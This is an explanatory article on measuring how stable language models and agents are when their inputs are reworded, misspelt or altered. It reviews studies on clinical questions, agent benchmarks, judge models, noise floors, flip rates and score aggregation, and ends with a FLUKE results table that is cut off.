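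The chosen option changed in 7% to 17% of rewordings, depending on the model and dataset. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Here too, a stable model could be inaccurate. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest rate of change in correctness, at 15% of questions, but it got only 29% of the original questions right. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest accuracy, at 72%, and also the highest rate of change, at 37%.

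The most disruptive changes were reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Abbreviations and the passive voice had less effect. In FLUKE's pronoun-matching task, by contrast, the passive was the most damaging change. So someone who tested a clinical model mainly with passives could get a reassuring result and miss the model's problems with the words patients use.

A general suite could reword these questions too, and would probably find some instability. But it needs a way to check that each rewording keeps the medical facts the same. Similarity scores can miss a negation such as "patient denies chest pain", so Alkaeed and colleagues used three models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They kept a rewording only if at least two of the models judged that it and the original implied each other. This removed 224 of the 2,000 rewordings. Two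 language models and a clinician reviewed the rest.

The clinician's review made very little difference to the final set. The language models rejected 23 of the 1,776 remaining rewordings, and the clinician restored eight of these and agreed with the other 15 rejections. This is some evidence that the automatic checks work. However, the clinician didn't review the 224 rewordings that the first filter had removed. If some of those were valid but differed more from the original wording, the study may understate how unstable the tested models are.

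### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file readers and calendars. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests how agents handle faulty information, rather than changes in its wording. It alters one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes and conversation carried over from earlier, or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error, which gives 12 families of perturbation.

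The study tested ten frontier models on two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon's tasks involve several software applications. The study used 25 tasks from each benchmark, with one altered copy of each task per family of alterations, so each model had 300 altered runs per benchmark. The alterations never change the correct outcome, and an agent that lacks essential information can ask a simulated user for it. Each benchmark's own grader scored the results, with partial credit on APEX-Agents and only a pass or a fail on Toolathlon.

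| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Relative drop | Toolathlon: original → altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
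| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks, but the order of the models by relative drop was very different. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest relative drop on APEX-Agents but the fourth smallest on Toolathlon. The rank correlation between relative drops on the two benchmarks is about 0.05, so a model's rank on one barely helps predict its rank on the other.

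Chance probably accounts for some of this reordering, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. GLM-5.2 solved only four of the original Toolathlon tasks. If it had solved three, its drop would have been about 41% instead of 56%. Kimi-K3 looks the most robust on APEX-Agents, but it had the lowest original score there. The Toolathlon tasks aren't a random sample, since the researchers used the 25 out of 79 for which all the runs finished within their computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 34% is also odd, because 25 single pass-or-fail runs can only give multiples of 4%.

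The two benchmarks also differ in which alterations do the most damage, at least for the five models with a full breakdown. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of change to the procedures and irrelevant additions were about equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. Brittlebench excludes this kind of change by definition.

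In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times earnings, the target costs 4.5 times earnings, and the target earns $466 million. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent didn't find it there or ask the user for it. It reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the price of the target.

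The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. Twenty-seven of them contain no remark from the model that anything might be wrong, and none contains a suggestion that its input had changed. Only ten of these runs come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell 41 points across 300 runs, so most of that loss must have come from partial credit or from runs the researchers did not read.

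Subtle errors may do more harm than obvious ones. When the researchers gave a tool a false description, Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 when they removed a tool or added a fake one. They suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and no error message appears. Judging from the percentages, the net loss was four tasks out of 19 in the first case and one out of about 20 in each of the others, so this is only weak evidence.

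AgentPerturb is better described as a common suite for agents than as a test built for one task, since the same 12 families apply to banking and to calendar software. It finds what text suites miss because it covers everything an agent reads, including its tools and notes.

### General and task-specific changes in TextFlint

*TextFlint*, the 2021 toolkit by Gui and colleagues, has 20 general changes and 60 task-specific ones for 12 tasks. One task-specific change is for restaurant reviews in which the model has to judge the opinion of one item. If the item is the burgers, "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" becomes "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". The average accuracy of ten models fell from 86.8% to 31.2% on reviews changed this way. A general suite can also reverse an opinion, but it has no way to select the opinion the model has to judge.

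For two other tasks, Gui and colleagues compared one general change, one task-specific change, and both together. In language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average loss in points.

| Task | General change | Task-specific change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition (F1) | spelling errors: 13.6 | unfamiliar names: 26.7 | 32.2 |
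| Language inference (accuracy) | synonyms: 6.5 | altered numbers: 35.4 | 37.7 |

The task-specific changes hurt performance much more, and adding the general one made fairly little difference. But the comparison used only one change of each kind, and all the models are old. A general suite can also test unfamiliar names, as FLUKE does by swapping in names from other regions.

Gui and colleagues also report, probably by mistake, that two changes together did more damage to an entity recognizer called TENER than the sum of their separate effects. In one table, TENER loses 45.6 points with both changes, but only 20.2 with unfamiliar names alone and 11.0 with the other change alone. Another table in the same paper gives the loss on unfamiliar names as 35.7 points, and several models' scores seem to have moved to the wrong rows. With the larger figure, the separate losses add up to 46.7 points,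 which is more than the loss with both changes.

### Testing in two stages

TextFlint's division suggests a way to combine the two kinds of test. Developers first run a common suite on their task to find weak spots, checking the gold answers and running the unaltered inputs more than once to measure the noise floor. They then write tests specific to the task. For example, if a hate-speech detector does badly on negated sentences, they can write pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that differ only in a negation.

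However, developers shouldn't base the second stage only on weak spots found in the first. A common text suite would never have revealed the problems with quotations that a writer condemns or with a number missing from an agent's notes. To find problems like these, developers can interview users, read complaints and list everything the system takes as input.

The second stage can take a lot of work:

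| Tests | Work involved |
|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, hate speech | 21 interviews; 3,901 test cases with five labels each, or about 19,500 labels |
| Wang and colleagues, code | Rules for each part of the prompt; about 2,250 ratings from human annotators |
| Alkaeed and colleagues, clinical questions | Three weeks of review by one clinician |
| Xu and colleagues, agents | About 6,500 agent runs, 6,000 of them on altered tasks |

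The hate-speech tests needed almost as many labels for one task as FLUKE's first round of checks needed for four. Native speakers wrote 36,582 cases by hand to extend the tests to ten languages, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Templates can reduce this work. For example, Röttger and colleagues produced 3,495 of their cases from 460 templates.

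What the reviewers check also matters. For TextFlint, three people rated each of about 50,000 texts, but only for grammar and plausibility. These ratings don't show whether the gold answers were still correct, so the money would have been better spent paying people to do the task.

A second stage can also be much smaller. CheckList's users built a suite for sentiment analysis in a day. A few dozen handwritten cases would have been enough to expose a detector that gets nearly every negated sentence wrong. Interviews and panels of annotators make more sense when mistakes have serious consequences, or when the developers don't know the users well enough to guess what will go wrong.

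## How can stability be measured when the output is free text?

In a classification task, an evaluator can tell whether an answer has changed by checking whether two labels match. This doesn't work for essays, because the essays a model writes before and after a perturbation can differ and both be good. The model may also write a different essay the second time without any perturbation.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Suppose a model compares time to a river when the request is spelled correctly and to a weaver when the request contains a spelling mistake. The two answers may share hardly any words, but the user has no reason to complain about either.

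The evaluator therefore has to decide which differences matter. There are four common ways to do this:

| What the evaluator compares | Two outputs count as equivalent if | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | both pass or both fail a check | A poor response can pass, and the checker may misread a good one |
| Extracted answers | the final answers match | "0.5" and "1/2" may count as different |
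| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) | the numbers are similar enough | Two different ideas about one topic can look alike |
| Ratings from a judge model | another model rates them the same | The rating may depend on how the evaluator words the judge's instructions |

### When there is an answer to check

FLUKE compares the correctness of responses in both of its generation tasks, checking the final number in maths and the constraints in instruction following. Each response passes or fails regardless of its length, so the flip rate works the same way as it does for classification.

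Checking whether a response follows an instruction doesn't measure anything else about the response. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly four paragraphs about a city. If a model writes four lively paragraphs for the original prompt and four repetitive ones when the prompt contains a typo, both responses pass and the flip rate is zero. FLUKE's generation results therefore cover arithmetic and checkable instructions, and don't show how stable models are at open-ended writing.

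Comparing extracted answers detects some instability that a correctness check misses. If the right answer is 17 and a model answers 7 before a change and 5 after it, both answers are wrong, so there is no flip, but the answers differ. The evaluator needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Because the same number can appear in many forms, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models react to reworded prompts, used Llama 3 70B to decide whether answers to competition maths problems matched the gold answers.

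### When the scoring causes the instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and the format of the answer options but not the questions. Four of the models were small and open, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

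The researchers scored most of the results in two ways. One was a conventional automatic method, which varied by benchmark. For multiple choice, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. For NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, they counted the words that the response shared with the gold answer. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they extracted the final expression and used algebra software to test whether it was equivalent to the gold answer.

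The other method used a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It received the question, the gold answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the gold answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no automatic method, so only the judge scored its responses.

The biggest difference was for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. When scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 when scored by the judge. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so under some templates the option probabilities evidently gave no information about what the model knew. Hua and colleagues partly blame rigid answer extraction, but here the option-probability method had no written answer to extract.

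The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(The first three rows cover the four open models, NarrativeQA covers Llama 3.1 and the commercial models, and MATH covers all seven.)

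The MATH result suggests that evaluators don't need a judge model if they write their rules carefully enough. On GPQA, however, the ranking still changed considerably with the judge, although with only four models a single swap has a large effect.

To check the judge, people marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 responses were either all right or all wrong. This share ranged from 52% for GPQA to 88% for SimpleQA. For the other 27% of questions overall, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template, so Hua and colleagues seem too generous in taking these results as evidence that the template hardly matters.

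Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, as scored by the judge, barely changed, yet people found that 7 of its 50 questions had a mix of right and wrong responses. The gains and losses must have largely cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4o in the earlier version of FLUKE.

The 73% also implies a rough flip rate. If one of a question's 12 responses differs from the rest, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree, or 17%. If the responses split six and six, 36 pairs disagree, or 55%. Because 27% of questions are affected, the average flip rate between two templates must be between about 4.5% and 15%. FLUKE's averages for most tasks fall in the same range. So the study is strong evidence that careless scoring can produce huge swings in accuracy, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable.

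The choice of judge made little difference on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses. Their standard deviation was 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini graded them.

The study's templates did not change the questions themselves, so its results can't show whether typos or dialect cause real failures. But changing a question can also cause scoring errors, as some of Brittlebench's results suggest, so anyone who finds a large drop in scores should read some of the failed responses before attributing the drop to the model.

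### Embedding similarity

When there is no gold answer, an evaluator can still check whether two responses mean roughly the same thing. An embedding model turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers), and cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

Jiang and colleagues used this method to show that models repeat themselves. They collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

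The random pairs, which make 0.8 look very high, are a poor comparison because responses to the same request share a topic and usually a length and style. Such responses will look similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) estimates how similar by comparing responses that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief who steals hours. The median similarity was 0.72 when the researchers grouped responses automatically across 50 prompts, and 0.70 in another comparison with 15 prompts. A similarity of 0.7 may therefore mean that two responses have nothing in common except the question. The paper also finds that a cut-off at 0.8 is only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea.

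Embeddings can fail in the opposite direction too, since they can miss a negation that reverses the advice in a response.

### Comparing how far the input and the output moved

Translation falls between a maths problem and an essay, because a sentence has many good translations but a human translation can serve as a reference. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, start from the observation that a change in the input's meaning should change the output. If someone replaces "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly", an unchanged translation would be the worrying result.

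Their criterion compares the two changes. Let x be the original sentence and x′ the perturbed one, let t and t′ be the model's translations of them, and let y be the reference translation of x. Then s(x, x′) is the similarity of the two inputs, from 0 to 1, and the relative loss in the output is

d = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t)

If the new translation is closer to the reference than the old one, d is set at zero. The score is

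S = s(x, x′) + d

A score above 1 means that d is larger than 1 − s(x, x′), so the output has lost more of its meaning than the input has, and the model is at fault.

In one example, a French sentence about lawsuits had a similarity of 0.81 to the original after three of its words were misspelt. The English translation became "de plus.", which isn't English, and lost 84% of its similarity to the reference. The score is the sum of the two, 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65, which indicates a clear failure by the model.

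Another of their examples shows a weakness in the measure. Typos in two words of the French for "It was in July 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month has disappeared, but the measured loss is zero, apparently because the reference begins with "This is". The input with typos scores only 0.54 for similarity to the original, although a French reader would have no trouble understanding it. With that score, the measure doesn't count the model's clear mistake against it.

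Both similarities come from chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. Michel and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human ratings of how similar the meanings were, but the correlation was only 0.59 for the French inputs and 0.50 for the English outputs. For French inputs with swapped letters, it was 0.38. Two other common measures, BLEU and METEOR, did worse overall. The formula works with any similarity measure, so an evaluator could substitute a better one. But the formula would still add an absolute similarity to a relative loss, and a score of exactly 1 is a rather arbitrary threshold for deciding whether the model or the input is at fault.

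The results support the earlier point about attacks that change the right answer. The researchers attacked small translation models by replacing up to three words per sentence. Only letter swaps consistently scored above 1 on average. When the attack could substitute any word, or any word with a similar embedding, the input lost more meaning by this measure than the output did.

The same approach could work for summaries, which also have references. It is much harder to apply to an essay or a metaphor, where a good response may look nothing like the reference. An evaluator could use the model's own original response as the reference instead, but would then count every difference as damage, including those that would have occurred anyway.

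### Running the same prompt twice

An evaluator can measure the noise floor, which is the ordinary variation between responses to the same prompt, by running the unperturbed prompt again. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with 30 open-ended requests, each worded five ways. They collected 20 responses per wording from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings.

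The second figure is 0.219 below a perfect score of 1, and the paraphrase accounts for 0.04 of that gap, less than a fifth. The other 0.179 appears even when the wording stays the same, so someone who had only the second figure might overestimate the effect of rewording.

Whether 0.04 is small depends on the scale. If responses with entirely different ideas still score about 0.7, then 0.04 is roughly a third of the gap between the score of an ordinary pair and that of a pair with nothing in common but the request. This comparison is very rough because the figures come from different sets of prompts and a paraphrase can slightly change what the user is asking for.

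Correctness also has a noise floor. If a model has probability p of getting an item right each time it answers, two runs of the same prompt will disagree on correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. On a test made up of such items, the model would have a flip rate of about 18% even with unchanged inputs.

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the noise floor. A model that always gets the same 90 of 100 items right and the other ten wrong has 90% accuracy, but its answers never flip between runs.

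If q is the probability of a right answer after the perturbation, the expected flip rate between the two versions is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running each version twice gives two noise floors, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), whose average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves

(p − q)²

So the difference is zero if the perturbation has no effect on the model's chances, and positive if it has one.

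It is important to run both the original and the reworded question more than once. Suppose a rewording raises the model's chance of answering correctly from 80% to 95%. The flip rate between the versions is 23%, but two runs of the original disagree 32% of the time. An evaluator who repeated only the original would subtract 32 from 23 and get −9 points, even though an amount of instability can't be negative.

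Squaring can also make a serious loss look small. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 70%, the flip rate exceeds the noise floor by only four percentage points. Evaluators who subtract the noise floor should also report the change in accuracy.

In FLUKE, this matters most for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which ran at temperature 1. Noise may partly explain why they were less stable than the other newer models in entity recognition. The published flip rates can't separate noise from the effect of the changes, but they give a rough upper limit on the noise, since every test includes it.

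That ceiling on noise is low for GPT-5 in maths, because its flip rate was zero on the problems with old-fashioned vocabulary. It is much higher in instruction following, where the least disruptive change, spelling, had an average flip rate of 5.8% across the five models, against 10.5% for all changes. Noise could therefore account for up to about half of the 10.5%.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee a low noise floor. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran 24 of 25 models at temperature 0 and gave them the same prompts twice. The two answers agreed between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Agreement was at least 99% in only about a third of cases.

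### How stable are the judges?

That study used models as judges, mainly to test whether a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. The researchers gave the judges 880 items that people had already labelled, each under two sets of instructions. One set might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The researchers then took each judge's agreement with itself when the wording stayed the same and subtracted its agreement across the two wordings.

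| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 |

After seeing the first judge's results, the researchers decided that a loss of less than two points wouldn't matter in practice. Only the losses in coherence and factual accuracy are clearly larger than that once they account for models from the same company not being independent evidence. Setting the threshold after seeing results hardly matters for coherence, because its loss is far above two points.

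Much of the loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were between adjacent ratings.

A noisy judge can look stable in this kind of comparison. These are two of the results for coherence:

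| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two set-ups) | 63.0% | 62.8% | 0.2 |

DeepSeek gives a different rating more than a third of the time even when the wording stays the same. This leaves little agreement for a change in wording to reduce, so DeepSeek appears almost unaffected by it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. The same rule would be sensible for any robustness test that subtracts a noise floor.

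The software used to run the judge can also add noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating twice for 99.8% of items when the researchers called it directly, but for only 68.4% when they ran it through an agent program that handled fifty items at a time.

*JudgeSense* replaces a version that the researchers withdrew, in which the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. The new version includes no OpenAI models, and nobody has independently confirmed that both instructions in each pair ask for the same judgement.

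These results conflict with those of Hua and colleagues less than they may seem to. Hua's judge had the gold answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, which is much easier than rating the coherence of a summary. The evidence for using judges is therefore strongest where there is a gold answer, and weaker for essays and other open-ended writing, where judges are most needed.

Evaluators usually keep the judge's instructions the same throughout a study, so the judge's sensitivity to those instructions won't create flips between the original and perturbed versions. But a second team using slightly different instructions might get different results from the same responses. Within a single study, the greater danger is that the judge will rate the same text inconsistently. Evaluators can measure this by having the judge rate a sample of responses twice.

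Judges may also struggle to compare two responses from the same model to the same question, as a robustness test requires, because the responses are likely to be about equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and compared the averages with ratings from four judges. The correlation was noticeably lower among responses that people had rated as similar in quality. Some of that drop would be expected with any rater, because correlations shrink when the range of quality shrinks. Still, a good overall correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a judge can detect the small differences that a typo might cause.

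### Judged tasks in ProSA

Zhuo and colleagues made an early attempt to measure prompt sensitivity with a judge. For each request, they calculate the absolute difference in score between every pair of wordings and average the differences, then average the results over all requests. If there are only two wordings and each response is either right or wrong, this equals the flip rate. The measure also works for free text because it allows scores between 0 and 1.

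One study tested five open models from 2024 on two sets of open-ended requests, with each request in its original wording and two rewrites. A version of GPT-4 scored every response against one from a reference model. For scale, the study also gives the average score difference between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

| Benchmark | Average difference between wordings | Difference between the two Llama models |
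|---|---|---|
| LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.013 to 0.036 | 0.167 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.249 to 0.266 | 0.275 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, rewording a request changed the score almost as much as switching between two models, one about nine times the size of the other. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that models are robust on simple requests but still sensitive on difficult ones.

That may be right, but their main results don't include repeated runs of the same wording, so we can't tell how much of the difference is noise. The judge on Arena-Hard-Auto chose among five verdicts, which the researchers converted to scores 0.25 apart. An average difference of about 0.25 is one step on the scale, and the coherence results in *JudgeSense* suggest that judges can easily move by one step. The comparison between the two Llama models contains the same noise, so it doesn't solve this problem.

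Some rewrites may also have asked for something slightly different. Annotators checked 100 pairs from each benchmark and rewriting model, and judged that 88% to 92% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

### How many items are enough?

Even a perfect measure of equivalence doesn't remove the sampling error of a small test. If a model flips on 10 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. This comes from the Wilson formula, where r is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96:

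(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The noise floor has its own sampling error, which makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose the flip rate is 10% after a perturbation and 5% when the same prompt runs twice. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference with 100 items runs from about −2 to 12 points. An evaluator would need roughly 430 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. FLUKE's tests have about 100 items each, which is enough to show that negation is disruptive but too few to distinguish most of the milder changes from noise.

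Collecting more responses to each prompt helps less than the number of pairs might suggest. Twenty responses to one prompt give 190 pairs to compare, but each response appears in 19 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The paraphrase experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* produced a very large number of pairs from only 30 requests, and another set of requests might give a different gap.

The usual solution is to treat the item as the unit. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples of the original size by picking whole items at random, with replacement. They recalculated the result for each sample and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval. Of the 87 combinations of judge and task that they were willing to interpret, 36 had too few items to reliably detect an effect as small as the one measured.

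## How can results from different tasks be combined into one score?

Evaluators who want a single score usually average their results over all tasks. That average depends partly on how they scale the results, how much weight they give each task and whether they average scores or ranks. In FLUKE's published results, these choices alone can move Llama 3.1 from third place to last among five models.

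### Points, percentages and errors

Suppose typos lower a model's accuracy by five points on two tasks, one easy and one hard:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before → after | 95% → 90% | 40% → 35% |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative drop | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Increase in errors | 100% | 8.3% |

Typos do more than twice as much harm on the hard task as on the easy one, measured by relative drop. But the number of errors doubles on the easy task and hardly rises on the hard one. The error count matters most to someone who has to find and fix the mistakes, while the relative drop suits someone who wants to know how much of the model's useful output is left.

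The same thing happens with current models. In the AgentPerturb results, GPT-5.6 Sol lost between four and five points on each benchmark, but its relative drop was more than twice as large on Toolathlon, where its original score was much lower.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, use the relative drop to compare 13 datasets, and call it the performance drop rate (PDR). They alter the instruction that comes before each question and leave the question alone, so a single typo can affect every item in a dataset. If P is the original instruction, A(P) the altered one, x a question, y its gold answer and f the model, then

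PDR = 1 − Σ M(f(A(P), x), y) / Σ M(f(P, x), y)

M is the score for one item, and the sums run over the whole dataset. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the PDR is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

They divide because the datasets use different measures and the models start from different levels. For classification, M is whether the answer is right or wrong; for reading comprehension it is F1, and for translation it is BLEU (overlap with a reference translation). Division removes the units, but it doesn't make the losses equally serious. A translation that loses a quarter of its BLEU score may still be usable, whereas a classifier that loses a quarter of its accuracy gives a quarter fewer correct answers.

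Averaging relative drops is also risky, because a PDR can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Suppose nine altered instructions each cut accuracy from 80% to 40%, and a tenth raises it from 2% to 20%. The first nine have a PDR of 0.5 and the tenth has a PDR of −9, so the average is −0.45, which looks like a large improvement. Adding up the accuracies before dividing gives a 47% drop instead.

This seems to have happened in some of Zhu and colleagues' results. When they took instructions that had harmed the performance of one model, Flan-T5-large, and tried them on another, Vicuna, the average PDR for one method was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Vicuna had probably scored close to zero with a few of the original instructions, and those cases dominated the average. Taken literally, the average would mean that the harmful instructions more than doubled Vicuna's scores.

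### The ceiling on a flip rate

Flip rates don't involve division by the original score, but they have a scaling problem of their own. Let a be the accuracy before a perturbation and b the accuracy after it. Each flipped item is right in exactly one of the two versions, so the flip rate U can't exceed a + b. Each flipped item is also wrong in exactly one version, so U can't exceed (1 − a) + (1 − b) either. And since the change in accuracy is the difference between losses and gains, while U is their sum, U is at least as large as that change. Together,

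|a − b| ≤ U ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

A model with 97% accuracy both before and after perturbation can have a flip rate of at most 6%, while one with 60% accuracy both times can have a flip rate as high as 80%. For the two tasks in the table above, U must lie between 5% and 15% on the easy task and between 5% and 75% on the hard one. The same limits apply to entity recognition, where Otmakhova and colleagues average the change in F1 instead of counting flips.

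An average flip rate over several tasks depends partly on how difficult the tasks are. Very easy and very hard tasks add little to the average, whether or not the model is robust. For example, a model that gets 3% of items right both before and after they are altered can't switch between right and wrong on more than about 6% of them.

Otmakhova and colleagues don't publish the accuracies behind their flip rates, so we can't tell how close each result is to its ceiling. The flip rates only let us calculate an upper limit on accuracy. Llama 3.1 had a flip rate of 18% on negated maths problems, so its average accuracy over the original and negated versions was at most 91%. GPT-5 had a flip rate of 7%, so its limit is 96.5%.

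One could divide each flip rate by its ceiling, but this magnifies random variation when models are very accurate. At 99% accuracy before and after, the ceiling is 2%, so two flips in 100 items would count as the worst possible result. Publishing both accuracies next to the flip rate is simpler.

### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses at random gets half the answers right when there are two labels and a quarter when there are four options. Suppose a model starts at 95% on three tasks and falls to guessing on all of them. Its relative drop is 47% with two labels, 74% with four options and 100% when it has to write the answer itself, although it has lost all its ability in each case.

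If c is the accuracy from guessing, the corrected relative drop is

(a − b) / (a − c)

This gives 100% for all three tasks. It also widens the gap between the easy and hard tasks in the first table. If the easy task has two labels and the hard task has four options, the relative drop rises from 5.3% to 11% on the easy task and from 12.5% to 33% on the hard one.

Correcting for chance is useless when a model's initial accuracy is close to guessing. With four options, chance is 25%, so a fall from 27% to 26% becomes a loss of 50%. It is better to leave such tasks out of the total and report that they were omitted.

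Zhu and colleagues don't correct for chance, and one of their results shows that a model can score below it. On SST-2, the film-review dataset that FLUKE also uses, Vicuna's average PDR was 0.83. That leaves an accuracy of at most 17% on a two-label task, where random guessing would average 50%. In many cases Vicuna had probably stopped giving a usable label, which is a different fault from misjudging a review. An evaluator should count unusable outputs separately, since their number can't be calculated from the accuracy.

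Chance also affects flip rates. A model that guesses at random each time flips between right and wrong on 50% of items with two labels and 37.5% of items with four options, but almost never on maths problems, because its guesses there are nearly always wrong.

### Five models and six tasks

These are the average flip rates (in %) from FLUKE for the five newer models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

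| Model | Sentiment | Pronouns | Dialogue | Entities | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

Otmakhova and colleagues don't publish the totals below, which are simple arithmetic on their task averages. Lower is better in every column.

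| Model | Six tasks equal | Two kinds equal | Scaled by task | Mean rank | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.57 | 6.23 | 0.85 | 2.33 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.08 | 6.69 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.45 | 7.80 | 1.08 | 3.17 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.73 | 7.51 | 1.01 | 3.50 | 12.7 |
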